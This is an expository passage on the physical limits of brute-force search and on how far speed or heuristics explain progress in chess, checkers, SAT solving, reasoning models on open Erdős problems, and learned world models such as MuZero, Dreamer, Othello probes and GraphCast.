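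Parallel processing doesn't raise Lloyd's limit, because dividing the same energy among more processors makes each one slower. The limit would therefore also apply to the machine that Newell and Simon set aside. Suppose that machine had to examine one more level of the chess tree every second, at one operation per position. An Earth-sized computer at Lloyd's limit can perform about 3 × 10⁷⁵ operations per second, so it could examine the 48th level in time but not the 49th.

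Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, applies the same reasoning to all the matter within reach of light since the Big Bang. He finds that it can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits. The following table gives the largest searches that various machines could complete if each possibility took a single operation:

| Machine | Operations | Half-moves of chess, with 35 moves each time | Yes-or-no variables |
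|---|---|---|---|
| Computer that performs a billion operations per second, for a year | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 10 | 54 |
| Earth-sized computer at Lloyd's limit, for ten billion years | 10⁹³ | 60 | 308 |
| The universe so far | 10¹²⁰ | 77 | 398 |

A computation that used the whole history of the universe could handle only about seven times as many variables as the ordinary computer handles in a year. No machine in the table comes close to handling the 10,000 variables of the black-and-white picture.

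Energy may not limit speed quite as Lloyd assumes. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) describes a quantum computer that performs G operations but passes through only a few clearly distinguishable states, however large G is. At any moment, the machine is in a combination of many neighbouring stages of the calculation. The timing of each operation is very uncertain, but these timings are linked, so the operations still happen in the right order. As G increases, the number of operations per second can grow without limit relative to the machine's energy.

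Jordan concludes that a limit on speed also requires assumptions about how densely a machine can store information and how quickly it can send it. Those plausible assumptions are enough to rule out a search that keeps pace with an exponentially growing tree. If signals travel no faster than light, a calculation that lasts t seconds can use only equipment within a distance proportional to t. The volume of that region grows as t³, so if the number of operations per second in each cubic metre is limited, the total number of operations grows at most as t⁴. Doubling the running time therefore allows at most 16 times as many operations, enough to search every combination of four more yes-or-no variables. The exact figures of Bremermann and Lloyd are thus less secure than the general conclusion they support, that faster computers cannot exhaust very large search spaces.

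### Counting positions instead of games

The comparison with chess has a different flaw: it counts sequences of moves, and different sequences can lead to the same position. White can bring out its two knights in either order, and if Black makes the same moves, the resulting position is identical. A program that has worked out the result of a position once can store it and look it up whenever another sequence leads there.

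Navigation programs record the shortest distance to each junction instead of listing every route. A grid of streets 100 blocks by 100 has about 10⁵⁹ shortest routes between opposite corners, but only 10,201 junctions.

Counting chess positions is harder than counting junctions. *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams without promotion* (Gourion, 2021) distinguishes a *diagram*, which records what is on each square, from a *position*, which also records whose turn it is and which special moves are available. Each square is either empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are 13⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10⁷¹, conceivable diagrams. Most could never occur in a game, for example because both kings are in check.

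In 1950 Claude Shannon estimated the number of legal arrangements of pieces on a chessboard at roughly 5 × 10⁴² by counting the ways to place all 32 pieces. His count included many impossible arrangements of pawns but left out those with captured pieces or promoted pawns. John Tromp's *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* reports a better estimate from 2021. He took a random sample of two million candidate positions, and he and others determined whether each was legal by finding either a game that leads to it or a proof that no game does. Gourion gives the result as (4.79 ± 0.04) × 10⁴⁴ legal positions.

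Gourion proved that fewer than 4 × 10³⁷ diagrams can arise without promotion, so nearly all of Tromp's positions require at least one pawn to have crossed the board and become another piece. Even the smaller count includes vast numbers of positions that no sensible players would reach.

A program that stores its results could solve chess by working backwards from the checkmates, although draws by repetition complicate this a little because they depend on earlier moves. At one operation per position, a one-kilogram computer at Lloyd's limit would finish in less than a microsecond. Memory would be a bigger problem. Recording whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss takes about 1.6 bits per position, or 7.6 × 10⁴⁴ bits in all. At one bit per atom, this would require about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of silicon, or one two-thousandth of the mass of the Moon.

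Exhaustively searching chess is therefore within the known physical limits, although Bremermann's comparison puts it far beyond them. It remains out of reach in practice. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) estimate that all the world's electronic computers together perform about 10²¹ operations per second. At that rate, one operation per position would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ years, or about a million times the age of the universe. Reilly and Lloyd also estimate that a modern transistor uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, so the calculation would use about as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes.

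The size of a search depends on how the agent describes its problem. Newell and Simon illustrate this with a chessboard that has lost two diagonally opposite corner squares. They ask whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the remaining 62. An agent could try every arrangement, but counting colours proves without any search that the dominoes can't cover the board. The missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, while each domino must cover one of each.

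Somebody still has to think of looking at the colours. Newell and Simon suggested that this may only replace a search through possible solutions with a search through possible descriptions of the problem, and they knew of no general account of how to find a good description. Faster machines can help with the second search too, but it may also be very large, as the search for coarse versions of cellular automata was.

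### If P equals NP, or if the computer is quantum

The case against relying on speed would be much weaker if someone found fast methods for problems that seem to require exponential search. *P* is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and *NP* is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. If P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, then polynomial-time methods exist for solving the puzzle with 100 switches and for finding the most likely explanation in a Bayesian network.

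Such a method might still be too slow to use. If it took n¹⁰⁰ steps for a puzzle with n switches, a puzzle with 100 switches would need 10²⁰⁰ steps, whereas trying every setting takes only about 10³⁰. A method that took n³ steps would solve the same puzzle in a million steps, and a faster computer would then help a great deal. An agent with that method would have far less need for heuristics.

Some problems would remain hard even if P equaled NP. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed to play perfect chess on an n by n board grows exponentially with n in the worst case, if games can go on indefinitely. Their proof covers only how the time grows as the board gets larger, so it doesn't show how hard chess is on the ordinary 8 by 8 board.

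Quantum computers offer a smaller but better-understood improvement. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method that searches N possibilities in about

(π/4)√N

steps, even if nothing is known about where the solution might be. For the puzzle with 100 switches, this reduces about 10³⁰ steps to about 10¹⁵. At a billion steps per second, that would be the difference between 40 trillion years and ten days, although quantum computers are at present much slower than this at each step.

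Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in 1997 that a quantum computer needs at least roughly √N steps to search N options without any structure. The number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables, but a quantum computer can handle twice as many variables as an ordinary one in the same number of steps. A thousandfold gain in speed then adds about 20 variables, compared with ten for ordinary search. Splitting the search among a thousand quantum computers makes it only about 32 times as fast, while splitting an ordinary search among a thousand machines makes it about a thousand times as fast.

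Quantum computers can speed up some problems much more by exploiting their structure. The best-known example is factoring large numbers, for which Peter Shor found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm in 1994. Nobody has found one for NP-hard problems. With Grover's method and one operation per step, a one-kilogram quantum computer at Lloyd's limit could search 10¹²⁰ possibilities in about 46 years. Searching the patterns on the 100 by 100 grid would still take it about 10¹⁵⁰⁵ steps.

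## What chess, solvers and mathematics show about speed and heuristics

Many interesting problems are much smaller than that grid, and computers are now fast enough to solve some of them completely. In checkers and the last stages of chess, they can calculate exact answers instead of relying on judgement. Computers also play full games of chess far better than people, although they examine only a tiny fraction of the possible positions. It is less clear whether this is because they are fast or because they have better rules for deciding what to examine.

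### Games that computers have solved

Checkers, or draughts on an 8 by 8 board, has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that the game ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. The researchers' computers worked backwards from the end of the game to determine whether each position with ten or fewer pieces is a win, a loss or a draw. The resulting table covers 39 trillion positions and takes up 237 gigabytes. A program that reaches one of these positions can look up the result instead of using judgement. The part of the table for up to eight pieces took seven years to compute between 1989 and 1996, but faster machines computed it in a month in 2001.

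The computers searched only about 10¹⁴ more positions to connect the start of the game to the table. In total, the proof covered about one position in 3.6 million. The computers could skip the rest because a player who wants a draw needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves.

Schaeffer and colleagues used heuristics to decide where to search. A checkers program estimated how good each position was, and they at first treated every position with a clearly good or bad estimate as won or lost. After completing a proof on that assumption, they raised the standard for "clearly" and filled in the gaps, repeating this until the proof no longer relied on estimates. They also started the search from a line of play that human experts considered best. A bad estimate could slow the search but couldn't make the final result wrong. In 2023 Hiroki Takizawa reported a similar proof that Othello,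 with about 10²⁸ positions, is also a draw.

Nobody has solved chess, but complete tables exist for its endings. In 1997 they covered positions with up to five pieces, including the kings (Marsland and Björnsson, *From MiniMax to Manhattan*, 1997). They now cover up to seven. The most widely used set dates from 2018 and holds about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ positions in about 18 terabytes. A set for eight pieces would be roughly a hundred times as large, and researchers have worked out only parts of it. A game starts with 32 pieces, and the seven-piece tables cover about one in 10³⁰ of all legal positions.

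### Deep Blue

Until a game reaches the endgame tables, a chess program has to look some way ahead and estimate how good the resulting positions are. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. Its designer, Hsu (1999), reports in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that it examined about 200 million positions per second on 480 purpose-built chips. It normally looked about 12 half-moves ahead. With 35 possible moves at each turn, there are 3.4 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length, and Deep Blue would have needed more than 500 years to examine them all.

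Alpha–beta pruning avoids most of this work. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game even and is now considering another. If it finds that the opponent has a reply that wins the program's queen for nothing, it can reject the second move without looking at the other replies, because the opponent could always choose that one. At best, the program needs to examine only about the square root of the number of sequences. For 12 half-moves, that would take Deep Blue about nine seconds. But the saving depends on looking at good moves first. If the program always starts with the worst move, it saves nothing, so it needs heuristics to order the moves. As in the checkers proof, these heuristics affect how long the search takes but not its result.

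*The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) gives two explanations for Deep Blue's victory. Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster, thought it proved that brute calculation can match a human mind. Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata gave more credit to chess knowledge. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version in 1996, and the new one was about twice as fast. But Simon and Munakata estimated that, after pruning, it still had four or five continuations to examine for each player's turn, so doubling its speed let it look at most half a turn further ahead. Yet grandmasters who watched the match noticed that it played differently, especially in how it adapted to different kinds of position.

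Hsu supports Simon and Munakata on this point. His team treated speed as secondary to putting as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible onto the chips. They could have made the system two to four times as fast with more work on its software, but they spent the time on chess knowledge instead.

This explains why Deep Blue improved between the two matches, but it doesn't show that knowledge mattered more than speed to its overall strength. A version with the same knowledge and a thousandth of the speed would have searched about four half-moves less deeply and probably lost badly. The first chess programs tried to examine only a few plausible moves, as people do, and Marsland and Björnsson report that they played poorly because they often overlooked good ones. Programs that searched more widely replaced them, even though their knowledge of chess was primitive by human standards. Newell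 and Simon had therefore been too doubtful in 1976 about playing good chess by brute force.

### What the Bitter Lesson refutes

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton argued that throughout artificial intelligence, general methods that could use more computation, such as search and learning, had eventually done much better than methods that built in what people know about a subject. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

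Cheaper computation is the obvious reason to expect this, but it isn't enough by itself. Suppose hand-written rules help a program as much as a hundredfold gain in speed. If the price of computation halves every two years, a rival without those rules can afford the same strength after about 13 years. But the program with the rules can also use the cheaper computers, so it should stay ahead unless the rules stop helping. Sutton's argument therefore depends on his claim that they do stop helping, and often get in the way, because they complicate a program and make it harder to improve with more computation. He supports this claim with the history of the four fields, which is impressive evidence but doesn't prove that the rules will always stop helping.

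The best example is AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2018. It started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing 44 million games against itself. A neural network estimated who was winning and which moves were worth considering. A tree search then examined the promising moves more deeply and usually found better ones than the network had suggested. The network learned to predict the search's choices and the results of the games, which improved the next search.

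AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then the leading chess program, which evaluated positions with handwritten rules. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions per second and AlphaZero about 60,000, so AlphaZero didn't win by looking at more positions. These counts don't measure how much computation each program did, because AlphaZero's large network did far more arithmetic for each position. It ran on specialized chips, and its training had used thousands of them.

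The Bitter Lesson is therefore a strong argument against relying on heuristics that people write, but not against heuristics in general. AlphaZero's learned judgements about which moves to ignore are also heuristics, because they come with no guarantee. Sutton wanted methods that find good approximations to a complicated world without people supplying them. Simon and Munakata had also written that programmers could not provide all the patterns a machine needs to recognize, and that machines would have to learn them. They expected this knowledge to gradually replace brute-force search.

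After that match, Stockfish adopted a small, fast neural network in 2020 and dropped its hand-written evaluation in 2023. It has won most of the main computer championships since 2020, with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, usually among its closest rivals. Stockfish still examines far more positions than Leela, so the best programs combine learned evaluation with different amounts of search.

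Some hand-written rules have also survived. Stockfish still uses the null-move heuristic, which Marsland and Björnsson describe. The program calculates what would happen if it passed its turn. If its position would still be so strong that the opponent would never allow it, the program skips the full search. The rule can fail when every available move would worsen the player's position, so programs have to switch it off where such positions are likely. Stockfish's developers still write changes to rules of this kind by hand, and they use many thousands of test games to decide which changes to keep.

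### Exchanging training for search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search extra training can replace. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces, each trying to connect opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, then tested some of the 9 by 9 versions with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move.

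On that board, ten times as much computation in training could replace about 15 times as much in play without weakening the program. This trade is possible until the search is down to a single position. Training takes more computation at the start but needs to be done only once. By Jones's figures, training ten times as long saves computation overall if the program would otherwise use more than about ten times the original training computation to choose moves. Jones suggests that training is harder because it has to improve play in every position that might come up, while a search deals only with the position on the board.

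He also found that the computation needed to learn perfect play, as far as he could measure it, increased sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. Going from 8 by 8 to 9 by 9 adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty or hold either player's piece, so there are about 130 million (3¹⁷) times as many conceivable boards. The networks must therefore have learned patterns that apply to enormous numbers of boards. But the computation still grows exponentially, and if it continued to do so at the same rate up to a 19 by 19 board, training would take about 280 million times as much computation as for 9 by 9.

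Within the range where more training helps, a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two games in three, so each doubling of hardware speed brings a steady improvement. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) mentions similar results for Connect Four and Pentago.

### Old solvers on new computers

Board games may be unusual because a program can play itself as often as it likes. The puzzle with switches and conditions gives a more direct comparison of speed with method. Computer scientists call it the satisfiability problem, or SAT, and have held competitions for programs that solve it since the 1990s. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three old solvers and three new ones on computers from 1999 and 2019. They used 200 puzzles and allowed 15 minutes for each. The solvers' average scores were:

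| Solvers | On the 1999 computer | On the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| From 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
| From 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

Twenty years of better methods helped slightly more than twenty years of better hardware. But the old solvers on the new computer and the new solvers on the old computer tie at 124 if we count every puzzle solved by at least one of the three solvers in each group. The two kinds of progress also reinforce each other, since the new computer raised the average number of puzzles solved by 27 for the old solvers and by 97 for the new ones.

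The most important improvement in method was to have solvers add a new condition to the puzzle when they reach a contradiction. Suppose a solver turns on several switches, reaches a contradiction, and deduces that switches 1 and 9 can never both be on. It then adds the condition "switch 1 is off or switch 9 is off". In a puzzle with 100 switches, this condition rules out a quarter of the 2¹⁰⁰ settings. It never rules out a solution, because it follows from the original conditions. Solvers use heuristics for other choices, such as which switch to try next and which learned conditions to delete when memory runs short.

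Fichte and colleagues also tested programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. One that learned such conditions solved 31 puzzles on the old computer, while one that simply backtracked after a contradiction solved 4 on the new computer. When a separate program simplified the puzzles first, the backtracking program solved 45 on the new computer, so the ranking depends on details such as whether the puzzles are simplified first.

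Fichte and colleagues acknowledge that other puzzles might give a different result. They chose puzzles that were neither hopeless for the old solvers nor trivial for the new ones. Developers had often used the same set to tune their solvers, which probably favoured the new ones. But the test excluded parallel solvers, so it left out much of what modern hardware can do. Even so, solvers now routinely handle industrial puzzles with hundreds of thousands of switches, far more than any computer could manage by trying every setting, so these puzzles must contain a great deal of structure that solvers can use.

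### Longer thinking in language models

Since 2024, AI companies have trained language models to write out long chains of working before they answer. These *reasoning models* can use extra computation to work longer on one attempt or to make more attempts. When OpenAI introduced the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, it reported that accuracy rose fairly steadily as the amount of thinking multiplied. On a competition for American school students, o1 got 74% of the questions right with one attempt per question. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a learned scoring system to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o, which didn't have this training, got 12%.

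Such competitions are now too easy to distinguish the leading models. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) instead uses 68 conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

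Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other four solved none. The researchers underestimated Astra's prices, which were not yet public, so its failed attempts went over budget, costing between $545 and $572. Astra also solved a third conjecture, but that didn't count because it cost $405.

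The research organization Epoch AI, which ran the tests, then let Astra try again with larger budgets and various set-ups. Over all the attempts, including the first run, it solved five of the 68:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

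The cheapest successful attempts, one per problem, cost $1,586 in total, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Nearly all the money went on attempts that failed, and nobody could have known in advance which ones to skip. This matters when a company announces only its successes. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes an August 2026 statement in which OpenAI put the cost of finding solutions to ten other open problems at roughly $2,000. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that such announcements often leave out how many attempts failed.

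The scores probably understate how much mathematics the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can take more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that came to 1.2 million lines in Lean. The number of solved conjectures has risen quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

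Astra can't have found its proofs by enumeration. With 100 symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-character texts, and Lean would reject nearly all of them. The pattern of successes suggests that the search had good guidance on some problems and little on others. About 14 of roughly 200 attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same 7% chance, Astra would almost certainly not have succeeded in all ten attempts on problems 74 and 126 and failed in all 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures. Its proofs of problem 126 used three different arguments, so it wasn't repeating one lucky discovery. Larger budgets and repeated attempts helped with the other three problems it solved, where success was less certain.

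Problem 548, which dates from 1962, is whether a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links between them must contain every possible tree of k points, where a tree is a connected network without loops. To prove that it must, Astra added up the number of links the first point has in every possible ordering of the n points. If the network has m links, the total is 2m(n − 1)!. Astra then showed that if some tree is missing, the total can be at most (k − 2)n!, so m can be at most (k − 2)n/2. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof surprisingly short. Astra may have tried many other ideas first, but it couldn't have settled the question by checking networks one at a time, because there are infinitely many.

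## What the world models inside current AI systems contain and omit

Programmers can give a computer the exact rules of chess or mathematical proof but not of traffic or the weather, so a system that deals with traffic or the weather has to learn how it works. Engineers build some AI systems around a learned world model and choose what it must predict. Most language models learn only to continue text, so researchers have to test them to find out whether they contain a world model and what it covers.

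### Models built for planning

AlphaZero searched ahead using the exact rules of each game. Its successor, MuZero, learns a substitute for the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes this learned model, which consists of three connected neural networks. The first turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third estimates from a hidden state how well the game will go and which moves look good. MuZero searches ahead by applying the second network repeatedly.

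During training, MuZero predicts five moves ahead, and training adjusts its three networks until the predicted rewards, values and moves match the recorded games and the results of the program's own searches. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble the board or contain enough information to redraw it. If a game's scenery never affects the score, the hidden state can leave it out. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and it beat the best earlier program on 42 of 57 Atari games.

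This simplification makes the model reliable only near the agent's usual behaviour. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 80 MuZero agents on three simple control tasks and games, then compared the rewards their models predicted for short sequences of actions with the real ones. The errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. They also had the agents search their models without the learned hints about which moves to try. This failed completely in two of the three environments, and in the third it did much worse than the same search with a perfect model. The hints normally keep the search among moves for which the model is fairly accurate.

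A model of this kind only has to give the right values for the policies it will be used to evaluate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how fewer models qualify as the set of policies and value functions grows, until only the true model is left. This fits the theorem that an agent with many deep goals must encode an accurate model. MuZero has one goal per game, so its model can leave out a great deal.

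The Dreamer programs keep more information about the images they receive. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which an encoder compresses each image into a short code and a decoder has to rebuild the image from it. The model also predicts the next code, the reward and whether the game will continue. Another network learns to act by practising on imagined sequences of 16 steps. Hafner and colleagues switched off either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value signals while the codes were forming, and found that Dreamer's performance depended mostly on reconstruction.

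Reconstruction also forces the model to use capacity on whatever is in view. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) reports that DreamerPro, a variant of Dreamer that doesn't reconstruct images, did more than five times as well as Dreamer on some tasks when researchers put real-world scenes behind the objects.

Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play, without interacting with the game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that a person playing inside the model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. Inside the best earlier model, a person could complete only five, and that model tended to add large structures the player had never built. Most of Dreamer 4's knowledge came from the video alone. When it was given the players' mouse and keyboard actions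 for only 100 of the hours, it achieved 85% or 100% of the benefit of having them all, depending on how image accuracy was measured.

But the model predicts from only the last 9.6 seconds, and in its predictions items in the player's inventory sometimes turn into something else. An agent trained inside it found a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long games, while experienced people need about 20 minutes to find one. It was still the first agent to find a diamond after learning only from recordings.

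### What counts as a world model

Researchers disagree about what counts as a world model, and *WorldFoundry* (2026) calls the lack of a shared definition a fundamental obstacle to progress. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) distinguishes a narrow sense, in which the model must predict what would happen if the agent took a particular action, from a broad one that includes anything that predicts or generates future states. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) uses the term for the record a language-model agent keeps of its task, its tools and itself.

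How people define "world model" affects how they judge progress. *World Models* (2026), a survey, argues that a video generator may earn the label because its output looks good, even if nobody can use it to compare actions, while a small model that supports excellent planning may seem too limited. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains that a model trained on video alone averages over whatever people did in the recordings. A model trained on dashboard camera footage would predict that a car stops at a raised drawbridge, because drivers do stop, but that prediction wouldn't help a driver work out how late she can brake.

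Researchers also disagree about whether world models should reconstruct images. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that rebuilding every pixel wastes capacity on irrelevant details of appearance, and that models should predict compressed codes instead. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, agrees that exact pixels shouldn't be the final goal, but values reconstruction as a way to find out what the code has lost. Dreamer's results give some support to both views, since reconstruction helped it on most tasks but hurt it when the background was busy.

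The Shanghai team defines a world model as a compression of the world's changes under limited computing resources. Under this definition, every world model is simplified, so the definition's popularity is not evidence that bounded agents need simple models.

### Boards inside a network trained on moves

The best-studied search for a hidden model concerns Othello, in which players trap lines of their opponent's discs and flip them to their own colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the moves of 20 million random games. Each move was one of 60 symbols, and the network was never given the rules or the board. The next move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorized games can't explain this, because the rate rose only to 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with one particular opening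 move out of the four possible.

Li and colleagues then trained a *probe*, a small second network that predicts the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe misidentified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% when the first network was untrained, so training had produced something like a representation of the board. Since the probe might be working out the board by itself, they also altered the internal activity until the probe reported a different disc on one square. The first network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

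Simpler probes, which just take a weighted sum of the network's activities, had failed on more than 20% of squares. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported that they succeed if the researcher labels discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". This makes sense, because the network predicts moves for both players in turn. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked how much of the board one can guess from the list of moves without working out which discs have changed colour, and found that the evidence that the network represents the board is strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

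Newer networks give similar results. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the layout of the board with up to 99% accuracy. But the model is imperfect. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up all the probability that the original network gives to illegal moves, and found that it grows during the game to 7.1% by move 58. (Li and colleagues counted only the network's favourite move, which is why their figure was so much lower.)

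### Good predictions from a bad map

A network can also predict well without a coherent model. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks almost always proposed possible turns, and a probe could usually tell which junction the taxi had reached. But if two routes lead to the same junction, a coherent map must allow the same turns after both. Networks trained on the shortest routes passed a test of this only about one time in ten.

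Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map that a network's directions implied. It contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over other streets. When they replaced 1% of a network's turns with other legal turns, the share of valid routes fell from almost 100% to about two thirds. The training routes averaged roughly 40 turns, and a route of that length has a 33% chance of including at least one such detour. A single detour therefore usually seems to have been enough to make the network's route invalid.

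Networks trained on random routes handled detours much better, presumably because efficient drivers never show what happens after a wrong turn. Random training data also helped in Othello. Cao and colleagues report that Vafa's tests found a coherent model of the board in the network trained on random games, but not in the one trained on championship games. The latter accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same position.

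In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues turned to planetary orbits. They trained a network on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Then they trained it a little further to report the force on each planet, and looked for the formula that best fitted its answers. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to

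m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The formulas that came out were complicated and wrong, and differed from one sample of solar systems to another. It is quite possible to predict orbits without forces. Kepler described them as ellipses decades before Newton explained why, and a few past positions are enough to determine an ellipse. A learner's preference for simple functions doesn't guarantee that it will find the one a physicist would choose.

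They applied the same idea to Othello, using networks whose predicted moves were nearly always legal. When these networks learned new tasks, they tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both, rather than relying on the board itself. This abstraction is sensible for a network whose only task is to predict legal moves, and it fails only when the network has to do another task. Poor results after extra training don't prove that the network has no representation of the board, since it may contain information that it doesn't readily reuse.

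Vafa and colleagues gave a version of the orbit test to three general-purpose models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). These models also produced wrong laws, although their training data surely included Newton's. They are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current models. In 2026 Ziming Liu and colleagues reported that a small network can learn Newtonian forces from orbits if its designers train it to predict continuous positions, add noise to its training data and limit its input to the most recent moments. With only the first two changes, it learned Kepler's ellipses instead. The original failure was therefore not caused by a limit on what such networks can represent.

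### Many narrow rules

Some networks seem to rely on a large collection of narrow rules instead of one general procedure. In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues examined the inside of the Othello network and concluded that it had learned a "bag of heuristics". One of its neurons, for example, activates after a particular kind of capture and changes the internal record of the discs involved. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) used small decision trees to describe what activates each neuron. The trees described about half of the neurons in one layer well, but the others had no such short description.

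In the same year as Lin's study, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found something similar in language models that do arithmetic. Some neurons respond when the answer lies in a certain range, and others when it leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. No single neuron adds the numbers, but together they usually single out the right answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates the rough size of the answer, while another computes the last digit, 5.

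A collection of rules like this is still a world model in the sense used here, though a long one, because one can use it to predict the consequences of actions. The rules of Othello fit on a page, while the network that Li and colleagues trained has about 25 million parameters. The network is still quick to use, since it predicts the next move in a single pass through eight layers.

### How much a network can store

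Researchers have measured the memory limit on an agent's model in neural networks. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on invented biographies and calculated how many bits of factual information the models could reproduce. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns, and found that they stored about 3.6 bits per parameter.

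Consider a model with 70 billion parameters. At 2 bits each it stores

70 × 10⁹ × 2 = 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits,

or 17.5 gigabytes. At 3.6 bits each it stores 31.5 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. Meta trained its Llama 3 model of this size on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so even the higher estimate leaves only one bit for every 60 tokens.

These figures come from fairly small models and artificial data, and nobody has shown that they hold for the largest systems. They also cover only what the parameters store, and a language model that can search the web or write notes to itself has access to far more. But the estimates confirm that a language model can't have memorized most of its training data, and that much of what it does well must depend on patterns. Morris and colleagues found that their models began to generalize when the data exceeded what the models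 could memorize.

### Learned weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is a good practical test because physics-based models provide a strong basis for comparison and forecasts can soon be checked against the actual weather. Those models divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. They are simplified too, since a thundercloud can be smaller than a cell. Halving the grid spacing quadruples the number of columns of air and halves the length of each time step, so it takes about eight times as much computation. A computer a thousand times as fast can therefore make the grid only ten times as fine.

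GraphCast, a weather model that Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2023, learned from 39 years of reconstructed past weather. It represents the weather as 227 quantities at each of about a million points, roughly 28 kilometres apart at the equator. From the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, it predicts the state six hours ahead, and it repeats this step to reach ten days. A ten-day forecast takes less than a minute on one specialized chip. In tests, GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of quantity, height and lead time.

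GraphCast has about 37 million parameters, fewer than the about 236 million numbers needed to describe a single state of the atmosphere on its grid. It can be this small because it receives the current state as input and has to store only how the weather changes.

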